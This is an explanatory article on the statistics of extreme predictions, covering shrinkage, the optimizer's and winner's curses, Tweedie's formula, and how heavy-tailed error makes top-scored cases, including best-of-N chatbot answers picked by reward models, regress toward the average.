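# Trusting Model Predictions in the Extreme Tail

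## What counts as an extreme prediction?

A predictive model uses what is known about a case to estimate a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, a child's adult height, or the quality of a chatbot's draft answer. Developers fit the model to past cases and check it on further cases of the same kind, most of them ordinary. Statisticians call the far end of a distribution its tail and the rest, where most of the data lie, its bulk. Extreme predictions pose a difficulty because nearly all the evidence for a model comes from the bulk, while people often use the model to make decisions about cases in the tail. A weather service needs its forecast most on the day of a record heatwave. A clinic that ranks embryos by a genetic prediction looks at the top of the list, and a company that has a chatbot draft fifty answers and scores them sends out only the highest-scoring one.

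### A score and its parts

An entrance exam is enough to show how this works. Suppose 10,000 applicants sit one. The mark that an applicant gets is the score, S. The college would rather know the mark that the applicant would average over a great many sittings of equally hard papers. That is the true value, V, and nobody ever sees it directly. The difference between the two is the error, X, which covers a bad night's sleep, a topic revised the evening before and every lucky guess. So

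S = V + X.

The same letters fit other predictors. For a temperature forecast, S is the forecast, V the temperature that actually occurs and X the miss.

Suppose the average mark is 500 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is 100. If the marks follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), about 68% of applicants fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. A mark of 700, two standard deviations above the average, is at the 97.7th percentile, meaning 97.7% of applicants scored lower.

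The spread in scores comes from true values and luck. If true values have a standard deviation of 80 and errors due to luck have a standard deviation of 60, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) are 6,400 and 3,600. If luck is also unrelated to ability, these variances add up to 10,000, the square of 100. True values therefore account for 64% of the variance in scores. This share is the exam's reliability, r, so r is 0.64. The correlation between score and true value, which would be 1 if they moved together perfectly and 0 if they had no linear relation, is the square root of r, or 0.8.

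E[V | S = 700] is the average true value among applicants who scored 700. The bar means "given", and the expression is called a conditional expectation.

### Rare, surprising or unfamiliar

People use "extreme" for at least three different situations, and the exam can produce each of them.

An applicant who scores 780 on an exam has an extreme score. If the exam board tried out its questions on a large group of school-leavers and a few of them also scored around 780, the case is rare but lies within the training range, the range of cases on which the board built the exam. Another applicant scores 620 but averages 760 across a dozen later exams. Her outcome is extreme, but the prediction was not, so she can be identified only in hindsight. A gifted twelve-year-old scores 510, which is an ordinary score, but the board tried the exam on nobody younger than 17. Interpreting his 510 like an eighteen-year-old's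 is extrapolation, a prediction for a case outside the training range.

Writers on forecasting usually define an extreme by the outcome. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, note that the literature has no single definition of an extreme event and follow common practice in taking it to be an observation in the tail of the population. But an unprecedented outcome is not necessarily an unfamiliar case for the model, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) caution in *Beyond the record*, a study of how AI weather models handle record heat, cold and wind. A temperature that breaks the record at one place may resemble conditions elsewhere in a global model's training data, and an atmosphere unlike any in the training data need not break a record anywhere. The researchers also defined records using the weather of 1979 to 2021, whereas the models they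 compared had training data ending in 2018, 2019 or 2021, so the same record can be further from one model's training data than from another's.

### Two questions that sound like one

With the numbers above, applicants who scored exactly 700 have an average true value of 628, because the best estimate keeps only 64% of the distance between the score and the mean. Applicants whose true value is exactly 700 have an average score of 700, because luck raises as many of their scores as it lowers. These results are consistent because the first is the average true value for a given score, while the second is the average score for a given true value.

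Of the 10,000 applicants, about 228 score above 700, about 62 have a true value above 700, and about 41 do both. So an applicant with a true value above 700 has about a two-in-three chance of scoring above 700, but an applicant who scores above 700 has less than a one-in-five chance of having a true value above 700. This happens because applicants with true values around 620 greatly outnumber those around 700, and enough of them score above 700 by luck to make up most of that group.

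An exam mark is a raw measurement, and its error is unrelated to the true value. The error in a good forecast is instead unrelated to the forecast itself, because the forecaster has already allowed for what she cannot know. When she forecasts 30 degrees, the temperature averages 30 degrees, so her high forecasts need no correction. But if we pick out the hottest days afterwards, her forecasts for them will be too low on average, however good she is.

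Judging forecasters only on cases that turned out to be extreme can be badly misleading, as a simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly noise, and compared two forecasters. One knew everything that could be known about each case and forecast its average. The other had the same knowledge but added an absurdly large bias of two and a half standard deviations to every forecast. Over all the cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the biased one. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the worse forecaster looked better. This reversal disappears when the predictable part of the outcome is large enough.

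The same effect appeared in real forecasts when Lerch and colleagues tested four statistical models of US inflation. When they kept only the quarters of highest inflation, every model appeared to be worse at predicting the current quarter than at predicting four quarters ahead, which makes no sense as a measure of skill. The press routinely selects cases this way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, it focused on the economists who had predicted the crisis and largely ignored their other predictions. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that the same problem affects weather records. Even an ideal forecast of the average is too low, on average, for outcomes chosen because they landed in the upper tail, and raising the threshold can be enough to increase the error.

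The right question depends on when someone has to answer it. Someone who must act on a prediction knows the prediction, S, and needs to estimate the outcome, V. Investigators after a disaster already know V and look back for S, so their findings are little help in deciding whether to believe the next alarming forecast. To answer the forecast user's question, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted and then averaging the outcomes in each group.

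### Why average accuracy says little about the tail

Grouping by prediction requires enough cases to group, and the number of cases falls quickly in the tail. For a normal distribution, the expected counts in a test set of 10,000 are:

| Score above | Standard deviations above the mean | Percentile | Expected cases in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 84.1 | 1,587 |
| 700 | 2 | 97.7 | 228 |
| 800 | 3 | 99.87 | 13 or 14 |
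| 900 | 4 | 99.997 | 0.3 |

An expected count of 0.3 means that nearly three in four test sets would contain no applicant above 900. The college would have to examine more than 300,000 people to expect ten such applicants. Many real quantities have fatter tails than the normal curve, which would raise these counts, but it is hard to estimate how much fatter from data that lie mostly in the bulk of the distribution.

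Weather archives are much larger, but they also contain few cases at the far extremes. For 2022, Van Velthoven and colleagues had two readings a day for nearly a year, covering all the world's land except Antarctica. In one standard reconstruction of the weather, they counted 5,129 cases of heat above the previous local record for the month. At the highest threshold, two units of local year-to-year variability above the record, only 28 cases remained, and some of those were probably neighbouring points in the same heatwave.

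So few cases have almost no effect on an average. Suppose a faulty machine misreads ten answer sheets at random out of 10,000 and gives each a score of 900, whatever the applicant wrote. The top 0.1% of scores now consists almost entirely of misread sheets. The average true value in that group is about 500, the same as for all applicants, so a place in it is no evidence of ability. Yet the correlation between score and true value over all applicants falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, and the average size of the error rises only from 47.9 marks to 48.2. Even if all ten sheets had come from applicants two standard deviations below the average in true value, the correlation would still be 0.78. An ordinary report on the exam's quality would show no cause for alarm, but a college with ten scholarships would give nearly all of them to applicants chosen, in effect, at random.

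The fault does more harm when the college selects from more applicants. If it picks the best of ten random applicants, the chance that a misread sheet is among them is about 1%. If it picks the best of a thousand, the chance is 63%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for reward models, which are trained to score the outputs of other AI models. A defect confined to a small top share of the scores can change measures of overall quality by at most about the size of that share, but it largely determines the choice once there are enough candidates that the winner usually comes from that share. In one of the paper's simulations, the errors were largest for the worst candidates. The scores still ordered candidates well overall, with a rank accuracy of 0.828, but the top-scored of 512 candidates was on average 0.6 standard deviations worse in true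 value than the top-scored of 32.

This shows that a model can be accurate overall and still be wrong in the tail, but not that this usually happens. Among the real reward models that Gui and colleagues tested, those with bad tails also had poor overall rank accuracy, which was nearly as good a warning as a measurement of the tail itself. Poor overall accuracy is therefore a reason to distrust a model's highest predictions, but good overall accuracy does not establish that they can be trusted. Stricter overall checks do not establish this either. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates that a set of forecasts can be calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities say, and still be wrong about extremes.

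### Three ways to go wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies what can happen at the highest scores. Goodhart's law says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Some variants require a person to interfere with the system or game the measure, but three require only that someone select high scores.

Choosing the highest scorers partly selects for luck, so their true values tend to be lower than their scores, as with the applicants at 700. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will seldom be the best players.

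Extreme values can have different causes from the rest. For example, ability can produce most high marks while a faulty machine produces the highest. Similarly, Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was designed for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, the relation between scores and true values can reverse, so that among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

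**The relation changes shape beyond the data.** A straight line may fit every case the developers had, because the curvature was too slight to notice over that range, but give badly wrong predictions further out.

The noise is the easiest of these to handle, because analysts can estimate its size from ordinary cases and allow for it. A change of cause or of shape is harder to anticipate, since the bulk of the data may contain no trace of it.

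## How far should an extreme score be pulled back toward the average?

Statisticians call the adjustment from 700 to 628 on the entrance exam "shrinkage." The estimate multiplies the score's distance from the mean by the exam's reliability, then adds the result to the mean. A short derivation shows why reliability is the right multiplier when noise is the only source of error in a score.

### The shrinkage formula

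Let the true values be normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ². Let the errors be normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and unrelated to the true values. The scores then have mean μ and variance τ² + σ², and the reliability is r = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose the estimate has the form μ + b(S − μ) for some fraction b. It misses the true value by V − μ − b(S − μ). If the miss were still correlated with the score, the score would hold information that the estimate had not used, so the best b makes that correlation zero. The covariance of V with S is τ², because the error has nothing to do with V. The covariance of the miss with S is therefore τ² − b(τ² + σ²), which is zero when b = r. For jointly normal quantities, zero correlation means full independence, so the miss averages zero at every score, however high. That gives

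E[V | S = s] = μ + r(s − μ).

People with the same score still differ in true value, and their true values vary around the estimate with variance (1 − r)τ².

The argument requires normal distributions only for the step from zero correlation to independence. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) shows that the same line has the smallest mean squared error of any straight line, whatever the shape of the distributions, as long as the means and variances are right. But without normality, the average true value at each score may follow a curve, and the best straight line can be far from that curve in the tail.

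Francis Galton observed this effect in the 1880s, when he compared the heights of adults with those of their parents. Children of very tall parents were tall, but on average only about two-thirds as far above the mean as their parents. Galton called this "regression towards mediocrity" and attributed it to inheritance from more distant ancestors. That explanation is unnecessary, since the effect also appears in the other direction, with very tall children having parents who are, on average, closer to the mean than the children are.

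The American psychologist Truman Kelley wrote the formula for test scores in the 1920s as r times the score plus (1 − r) times the mean of the applicant's group. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of group. If the group averaged 600 instead of 500, the same score of 700 would imply a true value of 664.

### An applicant at +4

On a noisier exam, the correlation between score and true value might be 0.7, which makes r 0.49. Scores again average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, so true values have a standard deviation of 70. An applicant who scores 900 is four standard deviations above the mean, and her expected true value is 500 + 0.49 × 400, or 696.

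That is 196 marks above the mean, or 2.8 standard deviations of the true values. So the multiplier is r in marks but the correlation in standardized units, where a score of +4 gives an estimated true value of +2.8. The remaining spread is 50 marks, or about 0.71 standard deviations. Her true value would have to be at least 780 to be as exceptional as her score. That is 1.68 times the remaining spread above her estimate, and the chance of it is about 5%. The chance that she would average 900 or more over many sittings is about 1 in 45,000.

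The estimate of 696 is right on average for people who score 900, but shrinkage underestimates people whose true value is exceptionally high. Applicants with a true value of 780 score 780 on average, but their shrunken estimates average 637. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage gives a larger mean squared error than the raw score for any case whose true value is more than √(2 + σ²/τ²) standard deviations from the mean. On this exam the threshold is 1.74, so shrinkage makes the estimates worse for about 8% of applicants and better for the other 92%. A college can't exempt the 8% from shrinkage because it sees only scores, not true values.

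### When some scores are noisier than others

In practice the analyst must estimate r, which often differs from case to case. Hull and Kolesár give an example from elementary schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, where each score is the estimated effect of one grade at one school on its pupils' test results. The 172 estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121, in units of the spread of pupils' results, and an average standard error of 0.052. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates left a standard deviation of 0.109 for the true effects. On average the formula kept 81% of an estimate's distance from the mean, and they estimate that this cut the mean squared error by 24%.

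Each shrunk estimate was the best available guess for its own school, but as a group the estimates varied less than the true effects did, with a standard deviation of 0.097 compared with 0.109. An estimate of how many outstanding schools a district has should therefore use the 0.109 figure rather than a count of high shrunk estimates.

Unequal noise can also change the ranking. Suppose a second applicant sits four papers of the noisy exam and averages 800. Averaging cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the reliability to 0.79. This applicant's expected true value is therefore 738, above the 696 of the applicant who scored 900 on one paper.

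This calculation assumes that noisily measured cases are no more likely than others to be exceptional. That was false in Charlotte-Mecklenburg's middle schools, where the low performers had the noisiest estimates, so a uniform rule would understate their real failings by pulling their scores too far toward the average. Hull and Kolesár correct for this by letting the assumed mean and spread of true values depend on the standard error. They warn that without a change like this, picking cases by shrunk estimates can do worse than picking them by raw ones.

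### Picking the top of a long list

People usually find a score of 900 by looking through many scores for the highest, and the longer the list, the higher the top score tends to be. The expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean when N is 10 and 3.85 when N is 10,000. The table applies this to the noisy exam.

| Applicants | Expected top score, in standard deviations | In marks | Expected true value of the top scorer | Overstatement | Expected true value of the best applicant |
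|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 654 | 575 | 79 | 608 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 751 | 623 | 128 | 676 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 824 | 659 | 165 | 727 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 885 | 689 | 196 | 770 |

Searching through more candidates finds better applicants, but each tenfold increase in their number adds less than the one before: 48 marks, then 36, then 30. The overstatement grows slightly faster than the gain, because luck accounts for slightly more than half of any high score's distance from the mean on this exam. A clinic choosing among a handful of embryos is near the top of such a table, and a company ranking thousands of machine-written drafts is near the bottom.

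The last column shows what a college would gain if it could see true values. Choosing by score captures 70% of that gain, a share equal to the correlation. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains why the highest scorer is so often not the best candidate. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. People four standard deviations above average in intelligence are, on average, ordinary in conscientiousness, and there are so few of them that hardly any will be outstanding in both. For every ten such people, there are more than 400 who are beyond +3 in intelligence, and about ten of those will also be beyond +2 in conscientiousness. These ten will usually be richer than the ten beyond +4 in intelligence. On a scatter plot, the points fill an ellipse whose rightmost point is lower than its highest point.

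Lewis adds that the top-scored candidate is still the best bet, since nobody knows which of the lower-scored ones is better. A correlation of 0.5 turns +4 into +2, though Lewis's post mistakenly attributes this to an R-squared of 0.5. An R-squared of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, which leaves +2.8.

### The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same overstatement in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. In its simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The chosen option's estimate is still 0.85 too high on average. With thirty options, the average excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

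The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they traced the original figures to a simulation error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original article. The overestimate falls to 0.07 only when the true values are three standard deviations apart.

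If the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the analyst still picks the same option. Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the error is in the forecast of how much that option will be worth. That forecast matters when someone has to decide whether the best option is worth its price, or when a plan depends on the total expected payoff of many such choices. Smith and Winkler correct the forecast by shrinking every estimate before comparing them.

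The winner's curse is older than the optimizer's curse and differs in that all N estimates are of the same thing, rather than of N different things. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971 for auctions of drilling rights, where the bidders all estimate the value of the oil under one tract and the company with the highest estimate tends to win and overpay. The rivals' lower estimates are therefore evidence about the true value V, and a winner who shrinks only its own estimate toward the average tract ignores that evidence.

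Geneticists use the term "winner's curse" for the inflated effect estimates of DNA variants that pass a test of statistical significance. According to *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases*, the inflation is worst when a study has low statistical power and the significance threshold is strict.

### Tweedie's formula

So far the true values have been normal. Tweedie's formula drops that assumption while keeping normal error of known variance:

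E[V | S = s] = s + σ² × (the slope of log f at s).

Here f(s) is the density of the scores, or how common each score is. It is the sum, over every possible true value v, of how common v is times the chance that error turns v into s. For normal error, the derivative of that chance with respect to s is the chance itself times −(s − v)/σ². So the derivative of f, divided by f, is −(s − E[V | S = s])/σ², and rearranging gives the formula.

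In the upper tail, scores become rarer as they rise, so the slope is negative and the correction pulls the score down. When the fall is steep, many more cases lie just below s than just above it, so most of the error at s comes from cases that scored too high by chance. If the scores are normal, the slope is −(s − μ)/(τ² + σ²) and Tweedie's formula reduces to the shrinkage formula.

Herbert Robbins published the formula in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, report that it dates back at least to a 1926 paper by Dyson and may have originated with Eddington. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, proposed using it to correct the largest of many estimates. The formula is useful because it relies on f, the observable distribution of scores, so the analyst need not know how the true values are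 distributed.

*Selective Inference*, by García Rasines, reproduces one of Efron's test cases, which shows how much this can matter. The true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so large values become rare more slowly than under a normal distribution. The true values and the error both have a variance of 1, so r is 0.5. The table compares the straight-line formula, which would be exact if the true values were normally distributed, with the exact answer for exponential ones.

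| Score | Estimate if true values are normal | Estimate if true values are exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

The two estimates differ by at most a quarter of a unit for scores between 0 and 3, where about two-thirds of the scores lie, but by 2.5 units at a score of 8. In the exponential case, the slope of log f settles at −1, so every very high score is reduced by one unit, while the straight line removes half of any additional distance from the mean.

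To use the formula, though, the analyst has to estimate the slope of log f, and the tail contains few cases to estimate it from. Of 5,000 cases drawn this way, about twenty score above 6 and about three score above 8. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) explains that the error in the correction is σ² times the error in the slope.

Efron's method sorts the scores into bins and fits a polynomial, of degree five in his case, to the logarithm of the counts. This gives a smooth slope everywhere, including places with almost no data. Datta and Polson prove that no distribution of true values could produce a log density that is exactly a polynomial of degree three or more. The fit can still work well where most scores lie, but in the far tail its slope depends mostly on the polynomial's highest power. A loosely fitted curve can also give a lower estimate to a higher score. Under normal error the correct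 estimate cannot fall as the score rises, so some statisticians constrain the curve to prevent this.

Other methods fit the distribution of true values, and each makes a different assumption about the tail. One popular method represents that distribution as a finite list of values chosen to fit the scores, so no estimate can exceed the highest value on the list. Another assumes a heavy-tailed distribution and barely lowers very high scores. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) therefore treats the choice between them as a substantive assumption rather than a technical detail.

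### Does a Bayesian need to correct for selection?

A Bayesian starts with a prior, an assumed distribution of true values, and combines it with a score to get a posterior, the distribution of the true value V given that score. If the prior is normal, the shrinkage formula gives the posterior's average. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to the odd consequence that the posterior should be the same whether the analyst picked a case in advance or picked it for having the highest score, because the posterior already takes account of the data. The Bayesian method therefore requires no correction for that choice, although classical statistics does.

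*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) supports this with a simulation. Senn drew ten true drug effects from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added error with variance 4, so r was 0.2. He kept one drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest score in another 500. The highest scorers had larger true effects, but the slope of true effect on score was nearly the same, at 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected ones. Selection made no difference to the average true effect at any given score.

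Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that selection requires no further correction because a fully specified prior is worth an enormous amount of data. Knowing that drug effects are normal with a given mean and variance is like having already seen the true effects of thousands of drugs, so nine more noisy scores add nothing. Mudd and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove more generally that the ordinary posterior is correct after selection if true values and scores both come from the assumed distributions and selecting a case also selects its true value.

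Those conditions can fail. García Rasines gives the example of a university that sees exam results only for the students it admitted. The university can use the ordinary posterior to estimate each admitted student's ability, but it must correct for having seen only the good results when it estimates the average ability at the school they came from, because selection removed the low scores without changing that average. Senn's own example is closer to the drilling auction. If an experimenter splits 200 measurements of one drug into ten batches and reports only the best batch, a Bayesian has to allow for that selection.

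A vague prior is no protection either. An analyst who wants to assume as little as possible may choose an "uninformative" prior with a very large variance, which brings r close to 1 and leaves the scores nearly unchanged. Given thirty worthless options, the analyst would then estimate the winner's value at two standard deviations. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, concludes that an analyst with such a prior must correct for selection explicitly.

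Even informative priors can lead to very different estimates. Senn considers a drug that scores 3 when the others in its chemical class average 1, with an error variance of one half and a total prior variance of 1. If the drugs' true effects are independent, the estimate is 2. If the class has 100 drugs with nearly the same true effect, it is about 1. If the drugs share only a fifth of their variance, it is about 2.2. For a drug tested alone, the estimate would be the same under all three priors.

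Dawid's argument is sound, but it makes the correction depend entirely on the prior, and for a top-ranked case, on the part of the prior that the data constrain least. Dawid himself warned, in a remark posted under Senn's 2013 article, that selection can "enormously" inflate an analysis's sensitivity to the prior. In the exponential example, two analysts could both decline to correct for selection and still disagree about the true value behind a top score of 8. An analyst with a normal prior would estimate it at 4.5, and one with an exponential prior would estimate it at 7.

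## When does a higher score stop meaning a better case?

Most of the examples so far had normal error, where a higher score always means a higher expected true value. With other error distributions, the expected true value can level off or fall as the score rises. The table gives the average true value at four scores on the first entrance exam for three distributions of luck, each with a standard deviation of 60. The normal distribution has light tails. The Laplace distribution, whose tails fall at a constant exponential rate, is on the border between light and heavy. Student's t with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails.

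| Score | Normal luck | Laplace luck | Student's t luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 564 | 570 | 576 |
| 700 | 628 | 624 | 635 |
| 800 | 692 | 647 | 635 |
| 900 | 756 | 651 | 585 |

The three estimates are within 12 marks of each other at scores of 600 and 700, but far apart at 900. If luck follows a Laplace distribution, the average true value at a given score never exceeds 651, however high the score. If luck follows a Student's t distribution, applicants who score 900 have a lower average true value than those who score 700. Scores above 900 are also more common in that case, with about nine applicants in 10,000 expected to get one, compared with 0.3 if luck were normal.

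### Good answers and lucky ones

Suppose a chatbot's answers are either good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0), in equal numbers, and a reward model gives each a score equal to V plus an error unrelated to V. If an answer scores 4, either it is good and the error was 3, or it is bad and the error was 4. The odds that it is good therefore depend only on how much more common an error of 3 is than an error of 4.

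If the error is standard normal, an error of 3 is 33 times as common as an error of 4, so the chance that the answer is good is about 97%. If the error is Laplace with scale 1, an error of 3 is only 2.7 times as common, and the chance is 73%. The ratio is the same for errors of 9 and 10, so a higher score can't raise the chance above 73%. The Cauchy distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom) has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist. With Cauchy error, the ratio for errors of 3 and 4 is 1.7, and the chance falls to 63%.

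| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 55% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 73% | 53% |

In the Cauchy case, the chance that an answer is good peaks at 72%, near a score of 1.6. A quarter of all answers score higher than that, and among those, the chance falls as the score rises.

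Comparing answers with equal scores makes Cauchy error look less harmful than it is, because high scores are so common with it. About 9% of answers score above 4 with Cauchy error, but only 0.07% do with normal error. Among answers that just make it into the top thousandth, the chance of a good one is 97% with normal error, 73% with Laplace error and 50.2% with Cauchy error, which is barely better than picking an answer at random.

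### Outliers that an analysis ignores

Statisticians knew about this effect long before anyone scored chatbot answers, though they mostly regarded it as a virtue. According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Bruno de Finetti described in 1961 how a Bayesian analysis could reject an outlier without any special rule. In 1973 Philip Dawid, who later drew attention to the selection paradox, gave conditions under which an expected value returns to its value before the data as the observation moves further and further away. Anthony O'Hagan generalised these conditions in 1979.

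*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of such results. When a surprising observation conflicts with the prior, a model built on normal distributions gives a compromise between them, which may be a value that neither supports. A heavy-tailed model typically favours one of the two and, as the conflict grows, wholly or partly rejects the other. In the simplest case, it rejects whichever has the heavier tail, so the analyst ends up ignoring the score if the error has the heavier tail and taking it nearly at face value if the true values do.

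This helps an analyst who wants protection from typing errors and broken instruments, but a user who picks the highest score out of thousands is selecting exactly the observations that such an analysis would discard. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the theory is far from covering models as complex as those in routine use.

### Selecting everything above a threshold

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) study what happens when someone deliberately selects cases with high scores. They assume that the true value V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean. They then consider E[V | S ≥ t], the average true value among cases that score at least t, as t rises without limit.

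Their main theorem requires the error to be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two subexponential errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. The chance that the sum exceeds t approaches twice the chance that a single error does. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) had already brought this class of distributions into the literature on outliers. The theorem also requires V to have a lighter tail than X, by enough that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) shrinks to zero for some p > 1. As t grows, E[V | S ≥ t] then returns to E[V], the average over all cases.

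The proof weights each true value v by P(X ≥ t − v), the chance that the error is large enough to bring the score to t. Far out in a heavy tail, an error of 1,000 is nearly as likely as one of 990, so this weight is almost the same for all ordinary values of v. Selection therefore keeps ordinary cases in nearly their original proportions. Cases with both a fairly high value and a fairly high error are too rare to change the average, because a single enormous error is more likely than that combination. Cases in which V alone comes close to t are also too rare, because V has the lighter tail.

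However, suppose the error's tail is light enough that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) shrinks to zero as t grows, as it does for normal error, and V has no upper limit. Then the average V among the selected cases grows without limit, whatever the shape of V's tail. A low-value case needs at least one more unit of error than a high-value case to reach the threshold, and far out in the tail that extra unit is very unlikely.

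Thomas and Kwa also consider the case where value and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution. If the mean is zero, the expected true value is exactly half the score by symmetry, which matches the shrinkage estimate for a reliability of 0.5. But a very high score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, with equal probability. The estimate averages these two outcomes, and hardly any case has a true value close to it.

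Some readers objected to the word "catastrophic", since the theorem shows only that extreme selection ends up no better than no selection. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model that completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. They also noted that the starting point can itself be bad. A developer who trains a language model to be safer has failed if the result is no safer than before. Still, the objection is correct about the mathematics. When V and X are independent, selection sets a minimum for V at each possible value of the error, which can only raise the average of V or leave it unchanged, so selection can waste effort but cannot make the average worse.

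Keeping the cases above a threshold also differs from training a model to score highly, as Thomas and Kwa acknowledge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to training with a penalty for departing from the original model.

### Three limits for bounded values

Many true values have a maximum, as when an answer can at best be correct. For this case Gui and colleagues prove a result with three outcomes, again assuming that the error is independent of the value. It depends on λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. As the score rises, the expected true value approaches

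E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

which is an average of the true values with extra weight on the high ones.

- If λ is infinite, as for normal error, all the weight goes to the top and the highest scores belong to the best cases.
- If λ is finite, as for Laplace error, the expected value reaches a plateau somewhere between the average and the best.
- If λ is zero, as for Student's t, every case gets the same weight and the expected value returns to the average.

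In the example of good and bad answers, λ is the amount that an extreme score adds to the log-odds that the answer is good. For Laplace error of scale b, λ is 1/b. Reducing the scale from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises the ceiling from 73% to 88%, and increasing it from 1 to 2 lowers the ceiling to 62%.

These limits describe arbitrarily high scores. The shape of the error's tail determines the limit, but the size of the error can matter more at the scores people actually see. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 3, the chance that an answer is good approaches 100% as the score rises, but it takes a score of 32 to reach 97%. The top score among 10,000 answers would be about 12, where the chance is 78%, so the Laplace error of scale 0.5 would do better over any realistic search.

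The same applies to heavy tails. Gui and colleagues simulated bounded true values, set the correlation between score and true value at levels from 0.5 to 0.95, and kept the highest-scored of up to 512 candidates. With Student's t errors of between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's average true value eventually fell as candidates were added, even at a correlation of 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates. The theorem guarantees an eventual return to the average, but these errors are so close to normal that the decline lies far beyond the simulated range. In the example of good and bad answers, the best number of candidates is 5 with Cauchy error, 11 with three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 with five.

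Gui and colleagues also give the exact condition under which a higher score never means a worse case, for independent error and any distribution of true values. The density of the error must be log-concave, meaning that the graph of its logarithm never bends upward. A rise in the score requires a larger error whether the answer is good or bad. The rise favours the good answer only if each further unit of error multiplies the density by a smaller factor than the last, and it leaves the odds unchanged if the factor stays the same. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. If the error density fails the condition anywhere, then for some pair of true values a higher score makes the better one less likely.

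Even when errors have light tails, a higher score can mean that an answer is less likely to be good. Suppose the error in the score is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for nine answers in ten and 3 for the tenth, regardless of quality. The chance that an answer is good falls from 83% at a score of 3 to 63% at a score of 5. It recovers to 90% at a score of 20, but practically no answer would score that high.

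Analysts may also have no test data from the part of the tail where higher scores become less reliable. Suppose one error in a thousand comes from a Cauchy distribution and the rest are standard normal. The chance that an answer is good rises to 97% at a score of 4, just as it would with purely normal error, but then drops to 92% at 5, 61% at 6 and 55% at 10. Only about one answer in 12,000 scores above 5, so more than nine in ten test sets of 1,000 answers would contain none. Gui and colleagues prove that however many candidates a test covers, its results are compatible, to within any tolerance, with a scorer whose winners later fall back to the average.

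### When bad cases are noisier

All of this assumes that the error has the same distribution for good and bad cases. If it doesn't, even normal error can give the worst cases the highest scores. Suppose the error is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. An answer that scores 1 has a 69% chance of being good. At a score of 4 the chance is 14%, compared with 97% when the standard deviations were equal, and at a score of 5 it is under 2%. Good answers still score higher on average, but an unusually high score requires an unusually large error, and most errors that large occur in bad answers.

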